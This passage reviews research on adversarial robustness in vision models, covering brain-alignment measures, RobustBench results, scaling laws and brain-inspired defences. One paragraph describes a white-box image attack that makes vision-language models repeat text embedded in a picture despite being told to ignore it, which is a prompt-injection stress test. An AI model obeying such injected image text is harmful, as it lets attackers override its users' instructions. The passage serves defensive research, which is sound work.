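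Feather and colleagues also tested each model's metamers on the other models. The other models usually failed to recognise the metamers that people could not recognise, so many of an ordinary network's invariances are specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. It optimised one image to match several networks, switching between them every few steps, and the resulting metamers could look natural and recognisable even when they came from late layers. Adversarial training may therefore make a network more human-like mainly by removing the invariances specific to that network.

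### Robust targets for decoding brain scans

Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, tested robust networks on the practical task of identifying from a brain scan which picture someone had seen. CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, represents each image as a list of 768 numbers. A linear decoder learns to predict those numbers from functional MRI, and a computer then finds the test image whose numbers are closest to the prediction.

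Bok and colleagues kept the same decoder but replaced CLIP with versions adversarially trained at 2/255 or 4/255. One training method, TeCoA, trains the model to match attacked images with the right text. The other, FARE, uses no text and trains the model to give an attacked image the same output that the original CLIP gave the clean image. The table shows how often the correct image ranked first in two collections of scans, the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) and the Generic Object Decoding dataset (GOD).

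| Model | Similarity to scans (NSD) | Correct image first, NSD | Correct image first, GOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.285 | 20% | 29% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 0.350 | 30% | 34% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 0.366 | 33% | 37% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 0.386 | 27% | 42% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 0.425 | 30% | 52% |

The similarity column comes from representational similarity analysis (RSA), which needs no decoder. Like the training on mouse V1, it compares brain and model through pairs of images.

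All four robust versions did better than CLIP on every measure in the table. The largest improvement on NSD was 13 percentage points, a relative gain of about two thirds, though the paper's text gives it as "13% relative". Accuracy was lower with a simpler decoder, but the robust versions still did better on NSD, where the top score rose from 4% to 10%. On GOD, one robust version scored 6% with that decoder, compared with 8% for CLIP.

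Some of the gain could come from the training images or objective rather than from robustness, because the robust versions had extra training that CLIP didn't, and no control had the same extra training without attacks. The ranking also depends on the measure, since TeCoA at 4/255 was the most similar to the scans but FARE at 4/255 was better at picking out the right NSD image.

### Decisions decoded from monkey neurons

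*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) found no such benefit when comparing networks with monkeys. It compared only the part of their neural activity that helps to tell two classes apart. If the classes are dogs and cats, the method finds the direction in a network's activity that best separates them. Each image's position along that direction is its decision variable, which measures how strongly the network's activity indicates a dog rather than a cat. The same calculation on recorded neurons gives a decision variable for the monkey. The decision variable correlation (DVC) measures how well the two variables agree across images of the same class.

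For example, three observers might give four pictures of dogs these values:

| Observer | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

If every cat scores below zero, all three observers classify perfectly. A and B also largely agree about which dogs are the most dog-like, with a correlation of 0.6. The correlation between A and C is zero, so C reaches the same answers in a different way.

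Noisy recordings would lower any such correlation, so the researchers split each set of neurons or units into halves and corrected for how well the halves agreed:

DVC = r_AB / √(r_A · r_B)

Here r_AB is the correlation between the two observers, and r_A and r_B are the correlations between the halves of each one.

The recordings came from V4 and IT in two macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures of eight kinds of object. The DVC between the two monkeys was 0.57. It averaged 0.29 between monkeys and 43 ordinary ImageNet networks, and 0.27 between monkeys and nine adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training therefore brought the networks no closer to the monkeys, but it did make them more like one another, with an average DVC of 0.69 despite their different architectures.

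The agreement among robust networks fits the finding that adversarial training removes peculiarities of single networks. But the solution they share differs from the monkeys', at least on this measure. The data come from only two monkeys, with 100 recorded neurons each, so the figure for agreement between monkeys in particular could change with more data.

### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

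The studies so far compared networks with people or monkeys mainly using photographs, rendered objects or metamers. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, published in November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues searched for images that expose differences between robust models. They used four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at 4/255: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L.

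Each image set two of the classifiers against each other. The researchers might want ResNet-101 to see a lion and Swin-L a race car. They started with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a photograph-like image, and searched for the numbers that minimised

−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to those classes. The sum is small only if both classifiers are confident in their different answers. The search compared batches of candidate images and used no gradients, so masking could not mislead it. With six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination, the search produced 1,008 images.

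Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit, and said how sure they were. Ten people judged each image. The researchers compared how well the classifiers and other people predicted a person's choices.

| Predictor | Images | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The four classifiers | Made to set that classifier against another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
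| The four classifiers | Made for pairs of the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers | All | 67.3% on average |
| One other person | All | 81.3% on average |

The experiment's design partly explains the poor scores in the first row. The two classifiers give opposite answers to each image, so a person always agrees with exactly one of them, and the four scores have to average 50%. The experiment could still have shown one classifier predicting people's choices much better than the others, but it didn't. In a simulation in which people's choices followed one of the classifiers, that classifier predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of them. In the actual experiment, none of the four classifiers came close to that, even on images that all ten people labelled the same way.

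The 17 further classifiers give a fairer comparison, because the researchers had not used them to make or select the images. They agreed with people much more often than chance, but 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. Even this gap may be larger than it would be for ordinary photographs, because the researchers used images on which two robust classifiers disagreed, and these may also be difficult for other robust classifiers. They did not select images on which people disagree, just as the altered chihuahua was made without using a viewer's own gradients.

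Among the 17 models, those that withstood attacks better did not agree with people more. The study included no ordinary classifiers, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought these models closer to people. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte that compared robust and non-robust models on small images. When the two kinds disagreed about an image, people tended to side with the robust model.

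These results are compatible. Adversarial training directly constrains a model's answers only within a small distance of each training image. BigGAN's lion-like race cars lie farther away, so two equally robust models can still draw the boundary between lions and race cars in different places.

### Why the measures give different answers

Some of the conflict arises because the measures compare different parts of the same brain activity. Suppose that, across pictures of dogs, 90% of the variation in a brain area's responses reflects the dog's size and 10% reflects how dog-like it looks. A model that represents size as the brain does, but recognises dogs by an unrelated cue, would explain 90% of the variation under regression and have a DVC of zero. A model that shares only the brain's representation of how dog-like the dog looks would explain just 10% and have a DVC of 1.

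Measures based on the whole response also differ from one another. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) divides them into fitted mappings, such as regression, and comparisons of image similarity, such as RSA. Researchers use the same two kinds when training models on brain recordings. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) found that different measures rank different models as closest to neural data, and that they differ in how much weight they give to the major and minor patterns of activity.

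A fitted mapping can also hide differences between models, so Li, Brendel and colleagues thought that matching similarities would constrain a model more tightly. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that stricter measures were better at telling families of models apart. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty fitted ordinary and adversarially trained networks to scans of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. But a change too small for people to notice could push an ordinary network's prediction for a face to an extreme value, while the predictions of adversarially trained ones moved much less. Adversarial training should make predictions steadier, though, and nobody measured whether the brain areas themselves stayed steady.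 Guo and colleagues' recordings suggest that neurons in monkey IT can be quite sensitive to such changes.

The choice of brain area may explain why robust networks looked more brain-like in the CLIP study than in the monkey study. Bok and colleagues pooled responses from across the visual cortex, including early areas, whereas Qian and colleagues used only V4 and IT. If adversarial training mainly improves the match to V1, it could raise similarity to the pooled scans without changing the DVC. The studies also used different models and pictures, so those differences could be responsible instead. Repeating the RSA separately for each area and calculating the DVC from the same scans would test the brain-area explanation.

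Measures of behaviour have a further complication, which is accuracy. One common choice, Cohen's kappa, measures how often two observers make errors on the same images beyond what chance would produce. Qian and colleagues show that if the observers' accuracies differ by d, it cannot exceed

(1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

If two observers' accuracies differ by 30 percentage points, their maximum score is 0.45, however similar they are in other ways. Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on unaltered images, so a behavioural score that depends on accuracy can make them look less human-like than they are. This may be one reason Hoak and colleagues found that many behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with robustness at the larger budgets.

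Adversarial attacks reveal when a network responds to changes that people ignore, while unrecognisable metamers reveal the opposite error, in which the network ignores changes that people notice. Adversarial training directly penalises only the first error. A classifier that gave every image the same label would be perfectly stable under attack, but its answers would not resemble human vision.

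## Comparison with adversarial training and the limits of neuroscience

Adversarial training sets the standard that a brain-inspired defence has to meet, so both its results and its costs matter here.

### The best results so far

RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*) is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers set it up because, after more than 2,000 papers on the subject, it was still unclear which defences worked. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, none of them newer than 2024. The most robust on CIFAR-10, by Amini and colleagues, keeps 75.28% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) had reached 73.71% shortly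 before with a network of the same design.

| CIFAR-10 model | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best entry in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Amini and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Amini and colleagues modify a network after training so that it ignores small deviations from each feature's average. Attacks have missed adversarial examples in networks with such flat responses before, so about 74% is the safer figure for comparison.

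On ImageNet at 4/255, the leaderboard's best model is a Swin-L transformer with the same modification, at 62.12%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* gives 62.3% for another adversarially trained Swin-L, measured on 1,000 images. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the two results are indistinguishable. The leaderboard does not include the largest training runs. A much bigger transformer, adversarially trained on about a billion web images, reached around 70%, 11.4 points above the previous record.

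### More images, most of them synthetic

The basic method has changed little since 2017, and most of the improvement has come from larger networks and far more training images. Adversarially trained networks overfit badly, and their robustness on new images starts to fall while the training loss is still improving. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now make more with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then generate new ones from pure noise. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) collects results that show the effect. All the networks below were trained against L-infinity attacks of 8/255.

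| Network | Synthetic images | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, L2 of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 55.3% | 62.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 70.7% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/2 transformer | 50 million | 71.3% | 72.0% |

Huang, Chen and Lin also used the diffusion model in a second way, which closely resembles training on brain recordings. During a classifier's adversarial training, they added a loss term that pulled its internal activity towards the diffusion model's activity for the same image. This raised the transformer's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.3% to 72.0%, and a ConvNeXt-B network's on ImageNet from 54.3% to 56.4%. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose.

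They then replaced the diffusion model with a classifier with the same architecture, trained on equally noisy images. In the version with a million synthetic images, robust accuracy fell from 64.1% to 62.6%, which is lower than with no extra target. So the choice of target matters, and a useful target doesn't have to come from a brain. None of the studies with brain recordings used an artificial target this informative as a control.

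### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether even more computation would solve the problem. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted the loss with a formula of the kind used for language models:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α and β are constants the researchers estimated from the training runs. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Poorer synthetic images raise both B and E.

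The formula implied that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used it to beat the previous record by about a percentage point, with the same computation and less than a third of the weights. But the formula predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The group's best model took a little over 10²¹ operations.

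To find out what the remaining 10% consisted of, they had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. The three people were right on about 64% of these images on average. Assuming they would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the model classified correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

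The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

The match between 90.46% and the predicted limit is suggestive, but the evidence is weak. Three colleagues are a small sample, and the assumption about the other 7,371 images favours them. The 96.5% figure is partly circular, because the same people's answers decided which images counted as valid. The attacks had also targeted the network, not the people. The evidence does show that a perfect score at 8/255 is the wrong goal for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, since some of the permitted changes turn a horse into something people no longer call a horse.

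Instead of training a model for longer, researchers can let it compute for longer on each image. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zaremba and colleagues found longer reasoning made language models harder to attack through text but helped little against altered images. Attacks transferred from another model fooled their system 46% of the time, and 39% of the time with the most reasoning they tried.

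McDonald and colleagues proposed that extra computation helps mainly when the model is already robust. In one test, they told models that describe images to ignore any text in the picture, then ran a white-box attack of size 16/255 to make the models repeat that text. The instruction did not protect an ordinary model. For a model with extensive adversarial training, it raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1, which left the attack much further from success. This is a reason for caution about the idea that people resist attacks because feedback in the cortex has time to act, since more processing did little for these models without robust features.

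### What adversarial training costs

The most obvious drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation it requires. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal one, slightly less than the eleven times expected from counting ten attack steps plus one weight update. After training, the network takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one, whereas defences that average many noisy runs need extra computation for every image.

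The second drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered images. Papers usually report this accuracy for the robust model alone, so Bunzel looked up the figures for ordinary networks. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary network of the same architecture, which was available for 90 of the 186 models. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The gap has narrowed. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% on unaltered images, about six points below the best ordinary classifier, though part of that difference comes from architecture.

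The third drawback is that the protection is narrow. In the table of synthetic data above, using 50 million images instead of 20 million, along with a larger WideResNet, raised accuracy at 8/255 by 3.4 points but slightly lowered it under L2 attacks. The best model trained specifically against L2 attacks scores 87.3% at the same L2 budget, about 15 points more than any network in that table. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a wider test by Dai and colleagues, who attacked 16 models in nine ways at 20 strengths. Judged by the worst result over all the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

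The best-known weakness of adversarial training is common corruptions, and robustness to them is the usual argument for brain-inspired models. Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, compared four such models with plain and adversarially trained versions of the same base networks. They tested VOneNet on ImageNet and the other three on CIFAR-10. In the table, "Adversarial" means adversarial training at 4/255.

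| Brain-inspired design | Average: plain | Average: adversarial | Average: brain-inspired | Fog: plain | Fog: adversarial | Fog: brain-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal sampling | 66.9% | 75.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% | 60.0% | 80.6% |
| Mouse V1 data | 72.3% | 80.0% | 70.6% | 88.3% | 64.9% | 71.6% |
| Generative feedback | 67.5% | 76.9% | 77.9% | 80.1% | 62.3% | 89.5% |
| VOneNet | 38.1% | 31.1% | 38.2% | 43.4% | 7.0% | 30.4% |

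Machiraju and colleagues conclude that bio-inspired models beat adversarially trained ones on corruptions, but their averages are mixed. Compared with adversarial training, retinal sampling ties, the method using mouse data does clearly worse, and feedback does one point better. VOneNet does clearly better, but it only matches the plain network.

The methods differ more in fog, because adversarial training makes networks much worse at handling it. The researchers attribute this to adversarially trained networks relying too heavily on low spatial frequencies, while the brain-inspired ones also use medium ones. Only the feedback network did better in fog than its plain counterpart, so the other three have an advantage over adversarial training only because they lose less accuracy, or none. For someone who cares only about corruptions, data augmentation is a simpler option, and it helped far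 more than a simulated visual system in the EVNet experiments.

### Brain-inspired models at the same budgets

Machiraju and colleagues also attacked all these models with AutoPGD. For perturbations up to 1/255, the brain-inspired models were comparable to the adversarially trained networks and sometimes better, and they lost less accuracy on unaltered images. At 4/255 and 8/255, they fell well behind. The figures in earlier sections show the same pattern.

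| Model | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| V1 front end (Su and Kempe) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 9.5% |
| Multi-resolution model (Zhang and colleagues' attack) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 11% |
| Adversarially trained spiking networks (Wang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1% to 18% |
| Sparse code with competition (Bakiskan and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 39.5% |
| Best adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% |
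| VOneResNet50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 1.2% |
| EVResNet50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 3.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-101 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 42.2% |
| Best on RobustBench | ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% |

The attacks differ in strength, and all these numbers are upper bounds. The comparison is also unfair because the best CIFAR-10 networks trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, while most of the brain-inspired networks used none. But even the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues scores 44% on CIFAR-10 without synthetic data.

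The absence of such models from RobustBench is weaker evidence against them than it looks. The leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop when they classify an image, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes much more work. VOneNet with its noise switched on and sparse coding that computes its answer iteratively are therefore excluded, and the ranking alone doesn't show how they would have done.

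### Too little of the brain, or the wrong part

Supporters of neuroscience reply that these models copy very little of the brain. VOneNet, for example, copies nothing beyond V1. Mineault and colleagues call for much more in their roadmap, including systems that emulate the brain's representations and architecture, sensory systems learned from brain data, and AI models fine-tuned on neural recordings.

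The recordings so far have been small, with fewer than 10,000 pictures in the mouse and human studies and fewer than 500 neurons in the monkey V1 study. Adversarial training needed tens of millions of synthetic images to get from 55% to 71%. If brain data follow a similar scaling law, a comparable gain would require far more data than these studies collected.

Work since the roadmap has moved in the direction it proposed but has not yet produced a strong defence. Researchers can now use models of monkey IT to steer groups of neurons there. But the fly model, the most literal copy of a visual system in this literature, was easier to attack than networks without the fly's wiring.

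Copying the brain more closely did not reliably help VOneNet or EVNet either. Guo and colleagues' recordings raise a more serious problem. If single sites in monkey IT are about as sensitive as units in an adversarially trained network, a perfect copy of those neurons might do no better than existing methods. Supporters can reply that models should copy how the brain combines these neurons' signals, but nobody has recorded enough of the neurons at once to model that.

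### Generic ingredients and an unfamiliar enemy

Sceptics give more weight to the fact that the parts that worked were hardly biological. The noise did not have to resemble neural noise, and wavelets could replace the V1 filters. In the sceptics' view, engineers could have found the same ingredients by trying different filters and noise levels.

Noise worked well only with suitable filters, so the ingredients were not interchangeable. Researchers found a combination that worked by drawing on biology, although a better version later came from mathematics.

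Another objection is that the brain may have weaknesses that only an attacker able to calculate gradients through it could find. Natural selection favoured visual systems that cope with shadows, rain and partly hidden objects, but no animal faced such an attacker, so there would have been no pressure to remove these weaknesses.

Predators do face adversaries, though, since camouflaged prey and insects that mimic wasps have been evolving to deceive their vision for a very long time. Evolution works by trial and error and keeps whatever deceives, which is closer to a black-box search than to PGD. But the perturbations it produces are patterns on a body, seen from many angles and in changing light, with no limit of 8/255 per pixel. Such a history would favour robustness to large, physically possible changes, but it gives little reason to expect robustness to tiny changes spread over every pixel.

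No one has identified which brain mechanism engineers should copy. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, suggests that feedback may be the most critical missing piece, and also points to attention, eye movements and the long-range connections within visual areas. Many of the defences above started from one of these. More recently, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) proposes a defence based on oscillatory predictive learning, which needs the same test as the feedback networks.

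### Whether the budget is the right target

Borji mainly objects to how the problem is defined. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign has no reason to make it invisible, particularly when no person is checking what the camera sees. The norms used to limit changes to an image are also poor measures of what people notice. Rotating a picture slightly can change many pixel values and be hard to notice, while removing a few important edges can change what the picture shows even though the norm of the change is small.

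Borji would therefore drop the budget. If f is the model and g gives the true label, an altered image x′ counts as adversarial whenever

g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x)

A harder test of robustness would cover rotation, blur and visible patterns as well as small perturbations. Testers would plot accuracy against the strength of each kind of change, as psychologists do for people, rather than quote one number. Borji expects this harder problem to push researchers away from present architectures and towards models that rely on shape, as human vision does.

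Testing a model by Borji's definition on thousands of images requires a label for every altered version, and for large changes only people can supply it. Limiting the size of the changes avoids that work, but relies on the assumption that small changes never alter the label. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images of horses and deer show that this assumption can fail at a limit of 8/255 on tiny images, though it is much safer at 4/255 on large ones. RobustBench's maintainers defend norm-bounded attacks as the best-studied case and a place to start. A model that fails on changes too small to affect the label also fails by Borji's definition, so resisting such changes is necessary to meet it. Training that made networks rely more on shape did not make them robust to attack.

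It is less clear that doing better on the narrow test brings models closer to human vision. Reznik and colleagues found that robust classifiers disagree with people about generated images, and they expect that further gains on RobustBench will not reduce this disagreement. They suggest changing what models learn, for example by training them to model what images of each class look like as well as which label to give. Earlier studies of small images found that such generative classifiers predicted people's judgements better.

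Others suggest that, because people learn to see from years of continuous experience, a model with richer data might become robust without copying any neurons. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that larger models better resist changes such as masks and corruptions, with the success rate of these attacks falling roughly with the logarithm of model size, but the attacks did not use the model's gradients. CLIP trained on an enormous and varied collection of captioned images and is still easy to fool with gradient-based attacks. Captioned photographs may, however, be a poor substitute for moving through a world of solid objects, and no experiment here has tested that.

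### A small version of the alignment problem

Fort helped devise the multi-resolution ensemble and Ganguli co-wrote the paper on saturating neurons, but they no longer present adversarial examples mainly as the result of networks lacking some feature of biology. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), they call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for AI alignment, the task of making AI systems behave as people intend. In both cases, a system has to behave well on far more possible inputs than anyone could check.

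Their evidence concerns all the images that a network confidently assigns to one class, which they call its perceptual manifold. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was more than 90% sure that it saw, say, a cat. They then measured how many independent directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio:

d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. Ten directions with equal variance give d = 10. If one direction has a variance of 9 and another a variance of 1, d is only 1.2.

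CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values. For an ordinary network, the samples varied in about 3,060 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A set that spreads through nearly the whole space lies close to every image, so a small change to any image of a dog can produce one that the network classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets. The most robust network's set still had about 250 dimensions, and most of its samples looked like noise to a person, though a few resembled horses, dogs or deer. For CLIP, the set for a meaningless string of letters was about as large as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

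Two features of the method exaggerate the contrast. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about real test images, so a 90% threshold selects a more extreme set of images for them than for ordinary networks, which may partly explain why the sets differ. The comparison also uses only natural photographs to represent what people recognise. People would confidently recognise a cat under faint static, in a drawing or in odd colours, so they accept a much larger set of images than photographs alone.

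A cure for adversarial examples might not carry over to alignment. Nearly everyone agrees on what a picture of a cat is, and a tester can check a classifier's answer at once, but people disagree about how a general AI system should behave and often can't check whether it does. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that alignment may be even harder, since a decade of work has not solved the simpler problem. Adversarial training has already reduced the dimension from thousands to hundreds, but Salvatore and colleagues propose no mechanism, from the brain or elsewhere, that would reduce it to the level of natural images.
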